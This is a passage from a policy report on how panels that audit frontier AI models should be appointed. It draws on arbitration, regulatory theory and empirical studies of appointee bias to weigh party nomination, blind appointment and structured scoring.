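| Three nominees and a chair without a casting vote | 2–2 | None |

A casting vote, which is an extra vote that breaks a tie, makes the chair of a four-member panel very powerful. The three nominees can vote "adequate" or "inadequate" in eight combinations, and the chair decides the finding in the six where they disagree. Letting the chair vote only to break ties would leave the chair with too little power, because three nominees who all vote cannot tie and the chair would never vote. Without a casting vote, a finding needs three votes out of four, and the default outcome (what happens to the model if there is no finding) becomes much more important.

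### Whether parties accept findings from a panel they helped to form

The most common argument for party appointment is that it makes defeat easier to accept. Brower and Rosenberg, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, argue that a losing party is less likely to challenge a decision if it played an intimate role in constituting the tribunal. Giorgetti (2013), in *Who Decides Who Decides In International Investment Arbitration?*, likewise thinks that both sides have a strong interest in upholding decisions of a tribunal they helped to select. The argument needs three premises:

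- A finding is of little use if the parties resist it.
- Parties have more confidence in a panel when they have chosen one of its members.
- That confidence survives an adverse finding.

Resistance is a problem in arbitration because courts do not review the merits of an award and the system relies on losers paying voluntarily. A regulator with legal powers depends less on goodwill, since it could order the developer to hold back the model. But a developer that distrusts the panel could still go to court or be slow to hand over records, and in a voluntary scheme like California's it could stay out.

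Surveys support the claim about confidence. Giorgetti cites a 2012 survey, with more than 700 responses from practitioners around the world, in which 76% preferred each side to choose one member of a three-person tribunal. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, cites a 2017 survey in which 79% felt that party appointment gave a party greater confidence in the process. Only 7% had a lot of confidence in institutions to make good appointments.

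None of these figures shows that parties keep their confidence after they lose. The surveys measure the preferences of people in the field, many of whom are lawyers who advise on appointments or arbitrators who receive them. Rogers also cites a 2008 survey in which 84% of respondents said that their opponents had complied in full in more than 76% of cases. That is a good record, but without a comparison to tribunals appointed by an institution, nobody can tell how much party appointment contributed to it.

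Paulsson thinks that party appointment makes defeat harder to accept. In a bitter case, he argues, the loser believes that it named a good arbitrator who was outvoted by the opponent's bad arbitrator and a weak chair. The loser then sees the 2–1 decision as less legitimate than one made by a single arbitrator whom both sides had an equal say in choosing. Like the opposing view, this is an untested psychological guess, but it is at least as plausible.

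The history of arbitration supports a more modest version of the argument: a right to nominate persuades parties to submit to a tribunal. After the American Civil War, the United States claimed that Britain had broken its neutrality by supplying the Confederacy with warships, including the *Alabama*. In 1871 the two governments agreed to put the claims to five arbitrators, and each appointed one. The tribunal ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold. The arbitrator V. V. Veeder, whom Rogers quotes, believed that without the right to appoint there would have been no treaty, no arbitration and no award. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary AI audit scheme may likewise be more willing if it can nominate an evaluator. This argument has little force when the law already requires the developer to undergo an audit.

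Rogers also criticizes defenders of party appointment for caring mainly about how the parties perceive the tribunal and neglecting how everyone else does. This criticism applies even more strongly to AI. If the cyber panel finds the safeguards adequate, the developer will readily accept the finding. Hospitals and the wider public will still need convincing, and they might trust the finding less because the developer chose one of the panel's members.

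### Whether opposed advocates find more evidence

An economic argument about the evidence a panel gathers comes from *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), which models why a decision-maker might hire two people with opposed interests instead of one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives a compact account of the model.

The decision-maker can keep the status quo or move away from it in one of two directions. In the cyber example, suppose the model is already in a restricted trial. The decision-maker can approve full release, withdraw the model or let the trial continue. Evidence that the safeguards work favours release, and evidence that attackers can get round them favours withdrawal. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, the trial should continue.

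The decision-maker cannot observe how much effort an investigator puts into searching. A contract cannot reward the quality of the evidence either, because no court could verify it, so pay can depend only on the decision. This creates a problem when one investigator looks for evidence both for and against the safeguards. An investigator who finds a way around the safeguards moves the decision away from the status quo and earns a reward. If the same investigator also finds evidence that the safeguards work, the decision moves back, and the investigator is paid the same as for finding nothing.

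Let *K* be the cost of searching on one side of the question and *x* the chance that the search succeeds. An investigator who searches on both sides earns the reward *w* if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). An investigator who searches on only one side earns it with probability *x*. The second search raises the chance of a reward by *x*(1 − 2*x*), so it is worth making only if *w* is at least *K*/[*x*(1 − 2*x*)]. If *x* is a half or more, no reward is large enough to justify the second search.

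The decision-maker can instead assign the two searches to two people and pay each only if the decision goes their way. Each wins when their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*), so a reward of *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)] is enough. If each search costs $10,000 and has a 30% chance of success, the single investigator needs a reward of about $83,300 and on average collects $35,000 for $20,000 of work. The two advocates need rewards of about $47,600 each and on average collect $10,000 each, which covers their costs exactly, so the decision-maker gets the same evidence for $15,000 less on average.

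The most awkward difference between an audit panel and the model is that pay in the model depends on the result, which the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 both forbid for AI auditors. Nominees would therefore need some other reason to search hard for their side, such as conviction, loyalty or the hope of another appointment. Conviction would not weaken the argument and may strengthen it, since *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, finds that partisan investigators cost less to hire than impartial ones. The hope of reappointment is more troubling, because it is one of the main reasons to distrust auditors whom the developer hires.

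The model also assigns investigating and deciding to different people, whereas a panel's nominees usually do both. It therefore fits a panel with a neutral chair better than one with three nominees, where the advocates are also the judges. It would fit best if the nominees investigated and the chair alone made the finding, though the parties might feel they gain too little from nominees who have no vote.

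Beniers and colleagues also assume that investigators can neither forge nor conceal evidence. But a developer's nominee who found a way around the safeguards would have a reason to conceal it. The panel could reduce this risk by having all members work from a shared record of every test, or by letting the opposing nominee repeat the tests.

Their own contribution concerns timing. When both advocates search at once and one finds something early, the other can no longer win outright and may give up. To keep both working, the decision-maker has to reward each of them for a draw as well, which means sometimes paying an advocate who has done nothing. Taking turns avoids this, because the decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found. European governments often prepare budgets this way, with spending ministries arguing for money before the finance ministry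 looks for cuts. On the cyber panel, the developer's nominee could present the evidence that the safeguards work, and the affected parties' nominee could then try to break them. The drawback is that a fixed deadline leaves each side with only part of the time, and a developer waiting to release a model will press for a short one.

### Whether a third party prevents quiet deals

Some facts relevant to an audit concern the relationship between the regulator and the developer, and neither has much reason to investigate it. Ayres and Braithwaite argue for making a public-interest group the third party to regulation, first in the article *Tripartism* (1991) and then in the book *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

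They begin with a model of pollution control by the political scientist John Scholz. Each cell gives the tons of sulphur that the regulator gets out of the air and the cost to the firm:

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Each side does better in the short run by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. If both refuse, they get 75 tons for $3 million when they could have had 100 tons for $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is for the same two sides to meet repeatedly, so that each can punish the other for cheating.

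Repeated dealings also make it easier for a firm to win over its regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as a weight in the regulator's preferences. At zero, the regulator cares only about the public's interest, and at one it wants exactly what the firm wants. Past some point in between, the regulator prefers being cheated to fighting the firm, so the firm can evade the rules safely. The standard remedies are to rotate inspectors and limit their discretion, but these destroy the familiarity and flexibility that make cooperation possible.

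A third party could protect the public while leaving the cooperation intact. Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a place in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue or prosecute. The group could then punish the firm directly, or expose a regulator that had failed to. In their simplest example, workplace safety, an elected union representative would accompany the government inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit, and receive the report. The representative could also take enforcement action if the inspector wrongly declined to.

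A seat on an evaluator panel would give affected parties information and a role in the audit, but not the right to sue. The lack of that right matters most on a three-nominee panel. If the developer and the regulator had a private understanding about the cyber safeguards, their two nominees could outvote the affected parties' nominee, who could only write a dissent. The affected parties would still learn that something was wrong if the rules let their nominee publish, but to stop the release they would need a chair who agreed with them or a separate right to go to court.

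Ayres and Braithwaite also designed this simple version for applying settled rules, and they say it would make participation too narrow if the task were writing new ones. There is no agreed test for whether safeguards against cyber misuse are adequate, so a panel would partly be writing the rule while applying it. By their reasoning, one seat for all the affected parties might be too few.

They acknowledge that the case is purely theoretical and that tripartism will fail where the weaker party has no power or information of its own. They suggest that the state pay for technical consultants, which a hospital association would need to argue with a frontier developer about jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They also accept that companies can capture public-interest groups, and would guard against this by letting rival groups see what the current group agreed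 to and compete to replace it. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, and doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

### Whether a panel needs members who are openly partial

Unlike most defenders of party appointment, who insist that nominees are as impartial as anyone else, Rogers argues that every adjudicator has biases, including the neutral ones. The law often leaves room for more than one answer, she says, and people fill the gap with their own assumptions. Removing the nominees would therefore leave the other adjudicators' biases in place and make them harder to notice.

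Rogers is particularly worried about groupthink, in which a polite and cohesive group settles on a poor answer because nobody wants to spoil the agreement. Arbitrators are at risk because they value collegiality and unanimous awards. A known remedy is to have one member act as devil's advocate and attack whatever consensus emerges. Rogers thinks a party's nominee already does this by making sure the others have understood the party's case, challenging the majority and offsetting the other side's nominee.

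The argument is attractive for AI audits because evaluators often share a professional background and may share blind spots. But the classic remedy rotates the job of raising doubts among members, so that everyone gets practice and nobody becomes predictable. The developer's nominee would object in only one direction, and colleagues may soon discount objections they could have predicted before the evidence came in.

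The panel as a whole also has to be balanced. A panel of two opposed nominees and a neutral chair is balanced by design, but the balance of a three-nominee panel depends on the regulator's nominee. If a government is eager for its national champion to release the cyber model, two of the three members may lean towards approval, and the affected parties' nominee would offset only one of them.

In Rogers's account, a nominee may bring a sympathetic outlook to the case, but the role sets limits that allow a tribunal to tell proper conduct from improper. Reporting the panel's deliberations back to the developer would surely exceed those limits.

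### Paulsson's "moral hazard"

Paulsson rejects the whole practice. According to Rogers, he calls it an "ill-conceived" and "unprincipled tradition" that creates a "moral hazard", an insurance term for arrangements that tempt people to behave badly. In his Wolters Kluwer post, he argues that arbitration gets its legitimacy from an arbitrator whom both sides trust, and a party has no reason to trust a stranger its opponent picked. Each side chooses someone to help it win and assumes the other does the same, so the parties' contest continues inside the tribunal and nobody looks for a person both would trust.

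The temptation can affect eminent people. When the United States and Britain set up a tribunal to settle the Alaskan boundary, each side named three of its six members. One of the Americans was Elihu Root, then US Secretary of War and later a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. President Theodore Roosevelt sent the American members private instructions on the outcome he wanted. A century later, the Canadian funeral company Loewen brought a claim against the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The American appointee, a former federal judge, later recalled that government officials had told him before his appointment that if they lost the case, "we could lose NAFTA". The United States won. Giorgetti thinks that critics read too much into the conversation, since it was general and took place before he joined the tribunal. But an official who did not want to influence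 him would have had little reason to mention the risk to NAFTA.

Some nominees are also uneasy about being appointed by one side. In a 2017 address, Paulsson described a lawyer serving on his first ICSID tribunal, appointed by one side in a case involving Costa Rica. The lawyer wrote in a courteous dissent that the method of appointment created an "uncomfortable aura of conflict" from which only the chair was free, and that ICSID should consider prohibiting the practice.

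Paulsson proposes that the parties choose every member jointly or that a neutral body appoint them. Brower and Rosenberg reply that appointing a partisan is a poor strategy, because the other members soon notice the bias and stop listening, and one guaranteed vote out of three does not win a case. Their reply is reasonable where arbitrators know one another by reputation, and Paulsson himself says that naming a known partisan in such a circle would be folly. But AI evaluation is too new to have a settled circle like that, and on a three-nominee panel one guaranteed vote is half of what the developer needs. Several researchers have tried to measure how often appointees lean towards the party that chose them.

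Brower and Rosenberg also object to Paulsson's fallback, a vetted roster, because candidates would need political connections to get on it. Giorgetti adds that a roster would not remove bias, since parties would still pick their favourites, but from a smaller pool. She would keep party appointment but make it easier to disqualify biased arbitrators and bring in new ones.

By 2017 Paulsson had narrowed his proposal to a default of joint or neutral selection, which the parties could replace with naming one member each once a dispute had arisen. He said the only argument that could defeat him was that a party does not trust the appointing institution, and that naming one member protects it against a tribunal that does "something crazy" and cannot be overruled.

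That concession matters a great deal for AI, because there is not yet a neutral body that developers, governments and the public all trust. The previous section's main objection to neutral assignment was that somebody has to choose who appoints the evaluators, and nomination gives each stakeholder some protection if that choice goes wrong. The protection is only partial, because a panel still needs an appointing authority to fill empty seats and probably to choose the chair. A party that distrusts every available institution would therefore still depend on one of them, even after naming its own member. If a trusted body did emerge, much of the case for nomination would disappear, leaving mainly the arguments about evidence and quiet deals. Those would justify a seat for the affected parties more readily than one for the developer, which can present its own case without a vote.

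### The OpenAI–Microsoft panel

The closest frontier AI has come to such a panel was in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies had agreed that some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. Willison (2026) traces the attempts to make this definition workable in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. In October 2025 the companies announced that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

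Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft stood to lose. An obvious solution would have been a tribunal like those used in arbitration, with one nominee from each company and a neutral chair, and the companies may have had this in mind. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use.

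In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms, under which Microsoft's licence would run until 2032 and no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that wording that the AGI clause is no longer in force, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. The two parties to a contract can agree to drop a panel. A panel meant to protect hospitals from a developer's model would therefore need a basis in law, so that the developer and the regulator could not simply agree to cancel it.

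## Do appointees favour whoever appointed them?

A nominee might lean towards the party that chose them because the party picked someone who already leaned its way (the selection effect), or because the appointment itself made them lean that way, whatever they thought before (the affiliation effect). Sergio Puig, a legal scholar who has studied both effects, notes in Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* that people often confuse them.

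The affiliation effect can be deliberate or unconscious. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists*, a 2013 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes the "hired gun" from the expert who unconsciously shades an opinion to be a good member of the team. It also describes the outlier, who is selected because their fringe views happen to suit one side. On an AI panel, a hired gun would favour the developer in the hope of being nominated again, while a good team member would favour it but sincerely believe they were being fair.

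The two effects need different remedies. Not telling nominees which party chose them could prevent affiliation, but it would not change the views the party chose them for.

### Why voting records are not enough

Suppose that developers' nominees have voted "adequate" on 80% of borderline models, and affected parties' nominees on 20%. Here are two ways that could happen:

- Half of all evaluators are lenient and approve 80% of borderline models, and the other half are strict and approve 20%. Developers nominate only lenient evaluators and affected parties only strict ones. Nobody changes their mind after being nominated.
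- All evaluators are alike, and would approve 50% of borderline models if a neutral body appointed them. Knowing that a developer chose them raises the figure to 80%, and knowing that the affected parties chose them lowers it to 20%.

The voting records are identical whether the 60-point gap arises because appointers choose people who already share their views or because appointees favour whoever chose them. If nominees didn't know who had chosen them, the gap would remain at 60 points in the first case and disappear in the second.

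Comparing how the same person votes when nominated by different parties would help, but this isn't conclusive either. An evaluator might be relaxed about cyber misuse and strict about biological weapons. If developers nominated them for cyber audits and affected parties nominated them for biological ones, they would seem to favour whoever had nominated them.

The cases that reach a decision are also an unrepresentative sample. Puig and the political scientist Anton Strezhnev point out in *The David Effect* (2017) that investors anticipate any bias when they choose which disputes to file and which to settle.

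Voting records can also hide bias. Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, show that an arbitrator whose past decisions are visible may rule wrongly when the correct ruling would look biased. Similarly, if a panel published every member's vote, a developer's nominee who had approved five models in a row might be tempted to vote against a safe sixth one to protect their reputation.

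### Evidence that parties select

Few people in arbitration deny that parties look for sympathetic arbitrators. Rogers cites the arbitrator Juan Fernández-Armesto, who compares the choice to a prisoner's dilemma because neither side wants to name someone impartial while the other names a partisan.

Some of the most detailed data come from the Court of Arbitration for Sport. In *Can't Buy Me Arbitrator Love?* (2025), Johan Lindholm analysed 1,471 appeals that three-member panels decided between 1986 and 2022. He scored arbitrators on the outcomes of their earlier cases, such as how often their panels had upheld or increased a punishment. Parties were more likely to win when their nominee's record matched their interests. International sports federations, which appear before the court far more often than individual athletes, were better at finding such nominees.

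This is good evidence that parties benefit from choosing their arbitrators well, though it has limits. An arbitrator's score depends partly on the merits of the earlier cases and the votes of two colleagues. Parties who are skilled at choosing arbitrators may also be better at arguing their cases. Since every nominee in the data knew who had appointed them, some of the advantage could come from affiliation.

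### Judges at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, has fifteen permanent judges. A state that has no judge of its nationality on the bench may choose someone to sit for its case only. These "ad hoc" judges are the court's closest equivalent to stakeholder appointees on an evaluator panel.

Posner and de Figueiredo, in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), statistically analysed the dozens of cases the court had decided since 1946. They found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, examined cases from 2005 to 2016 and also found strong evidence that judges favour their home or appointing states. However, Puig and Strezhnev cite work by Voeten, who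 found no similar geopolitical bias in the rulings of the European Court of Human Rights.

The ICJ findings are based on real votes with serious consequences, unlike survey answers. But they can't show why a judge favours a state. An ad hoc judge might vote for the appointing state because it chose a lawyer who already agreed with it, because the judge feels some loyalty after being appointed, or because the judge is patriotic. The evidence from permanent judges is slightly easier to interpret. Their home state did not pick them for the dispute, so if they favour it, selection for that dispute can't be the reason, though nationality still could be.

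A judge from a rich country who favours another rich country was not appointed by it, so this bias must come from something else, such as the judge's background or outlook. Parties can exploit such biases when they choose a nominee.

A developer's nominee would have no tie to the developer as strong as nationality, so the ICJ evidence probably overstates how much the nominee would favour the developer. The comparison fits better for the nominee of a government that wants its national champion to succeed.

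### Randomising who appointed the arbitrator

To isolate the effect of affiliation, researchers need to randomize who appointed whom. Puig and Strezhnev (2017) did this in a survey of arbitration professionals, reported in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*. *The David Effect*, which used the same survey to study the role of the parties' wealth, describes the design in detail.

In autumn 2015 the researchers sent 28,832 emails to addresses on arbitral institutions' lists, many of them out of date, and received 628 responses. Puig bases the main estimate on 266 participants. Nearly 16% of those surveyed had served as arbitrators in disputes between investors and states, and a large majority had arbitrated commercial cases.

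Participants read a short description of a dispute over an infrastructure project, in which an investor accused a state of treating it unfairly and expropriating its investment. The tribunal had already reached a unanimous decision. The researchers randomly varied several details, including which side had won and how the participant had been appointed. Some participants learned that the investor had appointed them, some that the state had, and some that the two parties had done so jointly. Others were told only, "You were appointed to the tribunal."

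The participants then decided who should pay the legal costs. They could make one side reimburse some or all of the other's expenses, or leave each to pay its own. Puig and Strezhnev chose this question because the rules give tribunals wide discretion over costs. They expected a question with a clear legal answer to produce nearly identical responses, and the merits of a whole case would have taken too long to explain.

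Participants who knew which party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay costs than those who did not know. Costs matter in these arbitrations because a typical investor spends about $3.1 million on legal expenses, and the median award is only $10.5 million.

The parties' wealth, which should also have been irrelevant, had effects of a similar size. When the winner was the poorer type of party, participants were about 14 points less likely to leave each side to pay its own costs. In a second scenario, a contract dispute between companies, they were about 18 points more likely to award costs to a small local firm than to a Fortune 500 company. Affiliation therefore seems to be one of several influences on a discretionary decision, and not obviously the strongest.

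The survey has some weaknesses. Nobody was paid, no real party stood to lose anything, and the participants decided only a secondary question after the main one was settled. An arbitrator might favour their appointer when ruling on costs but not when deciding who wins. Very few of the people invited finished the survey. That doesn't undermine the comparison between groups, since the appointments were random, but busy arbitrators who ignored the invitation might have answered differently. Puig also acknowledges that the experiment cannot show how one member's bias affects a whole tribunal's decision.

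### Experts who scored the same case files

The closest experimental evidence comes from a study of forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts. Their work is more like an AI evaluator's than an arbitrator's division of legal costs is, because they examine a technical record and reach a judgement using an established method.

Lawyers seek out experts who are likely to support them, so in real trials the effect of being hired by one side is mixed with the effect of selection. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by deceiving experts about who had hired them, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They recruited experienced practitioners by offering free training, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. They then paid 108 of them to review offenders' files, leading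 some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. Everyone scored the same four files, which came from real past cases, according to Big Think.

The experts used two well-researched instruments to score offenders' risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The differences ranged up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

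The participants were experienced professionals. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie says their ethical codes require them to handle each case the same way regardless of who retained them. He was "surprised by how easy it was" to find the effect.

Telling experts about the problem may not help much. Afterwards, the researchers sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with everyone else. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the participants still did not recognise the bias in themselves. A panel member's declaration of impartiality, which most arbitration rules require, is therefore weak evidence of impartiality, even if the member sincerely believes it.

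This experiment is more realistic than the arbitration survey in one important respect, because participants thought that a real case depended on their work. The effect might be weaker on a panel, since experts retained by one side have a client and nominees are supposed to have none. Nominees also discuss the evidence with colleagues who have seen the same record and can challenge an odd score. But the experts worked on the files only briefly, whereas a nominee might spend months in contact with a developer's staff, which could make the attachment stronger.

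### Rogers's criticism of the evidence

Rogers, whose defence of openly partial members appeared in the previous section, thinks most research on arbitrators is badly flawed. Much of her criticism concerns work by Puig and by the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg, which found that arbitrators almost never dissented against the party that had appointed them.

Rogers objects that both men counted every separate opinion as a dissent, although some of the writers agreed with the result and only wanted to add something. In a dispute between Wena Hotels and Egypt, for instance, Egypt's appointee wrote two sentences accepting the whole award against Egypt but saying he was not persuaded that the interest should be compounded quarterly. Such an opinion may even hurt the appointing party, because it confirms that its own appointee agreed with nearly everything, which makes the award harder to challenge.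 She also complains that the two researchers paid too little attention to the large majority of cases in which the tribunal was unanimous, and that they mistook correlation for causation.

Her most fundamental objection is that research of this kind compares arbitrators' decisions with a "correct" outcome that may not exist, because in her view the law often has no single right answer.

The two randomised experiments avoid all of these problems. They do not depend on classifying opinions or on the few cases in which somebody dissented, and random assignment addresses the question of causation. They also do not need a correct answer, because the same file should not get a higher score when the prosecution appears to be paying, whatever the offender's true level of risk. The ICJ research avoids fewer of the problems. It uses votes, so it does not have to interpret separate opinions, but it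 cannot rule out selection.

Rogers has other objections to the arbitration survey. She quotes Susan Franck, who has run experiments on arbitrators and thinks that answering a hypothetical question in a thirty-to-forty-minute survey is very different from living through a case for two or three years. Random assignment doesn't remove that difference. The forensic experiment is less open to this objection because its participants believed the case was real, but they didn't spend years on it either.

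Franck also argues that the survey is confounded, because tribunals reliably shift costs in favour of winning investors but not winning states. This objection is weaker because the researchers randomised the winner separately from the appointment. Investor victories should therefore be spread evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences. The small sample is a better reason for caution. There were four kinds of appointment and four possible outcomes, which left only about sixteen people in each combination. The survey can be used to estimate an average effect, but the groups are too small to show much about whether investors' appointees lean more than states' appointees do.

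Rogers's strongest remaining point is that an experiment isolates one bias, while a real arbitrator is subject to several that may cancel out. Sympathy for the poorer party, concern for one's professional standing and fear of the consequences of dissenting could all offset loyalty to the appointing party. This is a fair reason not to assume that real tribunals show a 20-point lean, but other pressures might just as easily add to the lean. For example, a nominee who wants to be nominated again has a financial motive that the survey did not include.

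Rogers makes a different complaint about an experiment by Maria Laura Marceddu and Pietro Ortolani on how outsiders perceive investment tribunals. They concluded that public opinion would improve if the parties did not appoint the adjudicators. But they recruited people from circles critical of investment arbitration and asked them to compare "temporary adjudicatory bodies" with international courts that deal with human rights. As Rogers says, participants may have been choosing human rights rather than a method of appointment. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the public would trust an AI audit panel that includes nominees.

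The evidence suggests that affiliation biases appointees towards whoever appointed them, at least where a question leaves room for judgement, but the size of this effect on a working panel is unknown. The effect of selection is harder to measure but probably at least as important, since parties put so much effort into choosing their appointees.

### Blind appointment

If nominees favour a party because they know it appointed them, one remedy is not to tell them who did. In *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* (2016), Puig calls this a promising way to reduce bias, because the parties would still take part in forming the tribunal. He also warns that it has limits and practical problems.

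At least one arbitration institution, the International Institute for Conflict Resolution & Prevention (CPR), has a rule for blind appointments. According to the law firm Aceris Law, under Rule 5.4(d) the parties appoint two of the three arbitrators, who serve "without knowing which party designated each of them". Thomas Davis, a lawyer at the firm, said in 2017 that the rule was so new that nobody had reported a case using it. Rogers writes that parties generally avoid blind procedures when they have a choice.

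On an AI panel, the developer, the regulator and the affected parties would send names to the appointing authority, which would invite the nominees without saying who had proposed them. The parties could contact nominees before or during the audit only through the authority. A common fund would have to pay all the members, because a payment from the developer would reveal which members it had proposed.

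Davis expects interviews, disclosure and challenges to make blinding difficult. Parties like to interview a candidate before choosing one, which is incompatible with blinding. Nominees have to know who the parties are to declare any conflicts of interest. Challenges can also reveal who appointed someone, because no party objects to its own nominee. If the hospitals asked the authority to remove someone for bias, that person would know that the hospitals had not chosen them, so the authority would have to keep the source of every objection secret.

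Even a perfect blind would not remove the selection effect, because nominees would be as lenient or strict as before. Blinding might strengthen the effect, because a developer that could no longer count on a nominee's loyalty would have more reason to look for someone with firm views.

Even when appointments are blind, evaluators may be able to guess who chose them. Commenting on Puig's post, a reader named Florence Jaeger pointed out that parties choose people with a clear predisposition, so arbitrators may work out who appointed them once the tribunal starts discussing the case. The more carefully the parties select, the easier it is to guess. Suppose the developer nominates a lenient evaluator 80% of the time and the affected parties do so 20% of the time. A lenient nominee who knows only that one of the two chose them can be 80% sure it was the developer.

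Blinding also has drawbacks. A nominee who does not know which party chose them cannot make a point of checking that the panel has understood that party's case, which Rogers sees as one of the main benefits of the role. Having a nominee may also give the party less confidence if the nominee does not know who chose them.

### Whether blinding could work for frontier AI

Hiding from evaluators who appointed them works best when there are many candidates whose views are not widely known. Few people can audit a frontier model, and many of them have published their opinions about how dangerous the models are, so they may be able to guess who nominated them. An evaluator who has called for a pause in AI development would not expect to have been nominated by a developer, and one who had recently worked on good terms with a developer at its offices would probably guess who had nominated them.

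Hiding who appointed each evaluator would be even harder if the seats went to organisations, such as IVOs, instead of individuals. An IVO would know which companies had hired it before and which had complained about its reports. Its managers would also have a commercial reason to guess who had appointed it.

Developers could give hints too, by accident or on purpose. For example, their engineers might be noticeably more helpful to one panel member. Developers could also cheat outright. In a boundary dispute between Croatia and Slovenia, surveillance tapes allegedly recorded Slovenia's arbitrator passing secret deliberations to Slovenia's counsel and discussing strategy with them. A party willing to do that could easily tell a nominee who had chosen them.

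An appointing authority could make it harder for members to guess who chose them by filling some seats itself without telling anyone which ones. In the example above, suppose that the authority, the developer and the affected parties were each equally likely to have chosen a given member, and that half of the authority's choices were lenient. A lenient member would then be only about 53% sure that the developer had chosen them, compared with 80% before. But each party would sometimes have no nominee on the panel, and a stakeholder that joined the scheme to get a seat might not accept that.

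A wider pool would help more. The authority could recruit academics and security specialists who have no history with frontier developers and train them to run the tests, though this would take time and they would still need to prove their competence. For the next few years, blinding panel members seems likely to reduce affiliation only slightly, because most of them could guess who appointed them.

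It would be easier to blind the people who score the test results. Suppose the panel wants to know how much a model helps an amateur break into a hospital's computer system. Technicians could run the agreed tests, remove the developer's name and anything that shows which member asked for each test, and send the transcripts to outside scorers. The scorers would not need to know anything about the panel. They might recognise a famous model from its style, but they would have no appointing party to please. The members' leanings could still affect how they interpret the results, but they would all be working from the same scores.

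### Whether structured scoring reduces the bias

A scoring guide that specifies what to look for and how to turn it into a number is not enough to prevent favouritism. Participants in the forensic experiment used established instruments and still gave different scores to the same offenders. Pollution auditors in Gujarat likewise misreported physical measurements when the factories chose and paid them.

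We cannot tell from the forensic study whether scoring guides reduce bias, since every participant used them. To test this directly, researchers would give half of the experts a guide, ask the other half for an overall opinion, and randomise in both groups which side appeared to have hired each expert. They could then compare the gap between the two sides' experts in each group. Researchers could run such an experiment with AI evaluators and real test transcripts, and it would be cheap compared with a single frontier audit.

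A guide may help if its questions are factual. Puig and Strezhnev chose a question with few legal constraints because they expected arbitrators to agree where the law was clear. By the same logic, evaluators who lean in opposite directions should still agree on whether a model broke into a test server within two hours. They have much more room to disagree if the guide asks them to rate the model's "usefulness to attackers" from one to five.

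Even an audit based on factual questions requires judgement, because someone has to choose the tests, decide how hard to try to get round the safeguards, and set an acceptable failure rate. A developer's nominee could persuade the panel to use easy tests and then score every transcript accurately. The panel should therefore agree on the tests and the pass mark before anyone sees the results, and have at least two people score each transcript independently. If the developer's and the affected parties' nominees consistently give different scores, the chair will at least know which questions to re-examine.

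## What dissents reveal about appointed panel members

Tribunals deliberate in private, so outsiders rarely see how a nominee voted. The main exception is a published dissent. Researchers have counted dissents most carefully in investment arbitration, where foreign investors bring claims against states, but they still disagree about what the counts mean.

### Van den Berg's survey and the replies

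The argument began with a survey that Albert Jan van den Berg completed in 2009 and later defended in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (2015). He read some 150 published awards and decisions by three-member tribunals on which the investor and the state had each named one arbitrator. In 34 cases, about 22% of the total, a party-appointed arbitrator had written a separate opinion. All 34 had been appointed by the losing party, and no winning party's appointee had dissented.

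Van den Berg suspected that a "mandatory dissent" had developed, in which a losing party expects its appointee to dissent. Arbitrators dissented in only about 8% of commercial cases, and that share was falling, while the share in investment cases was rising. Later tribunals almost never cited the dissents, so he doubted that dissents helped develop the law. He wanted party-appointed arbitrators to stop dissenting until the profession had dealt with the problem.

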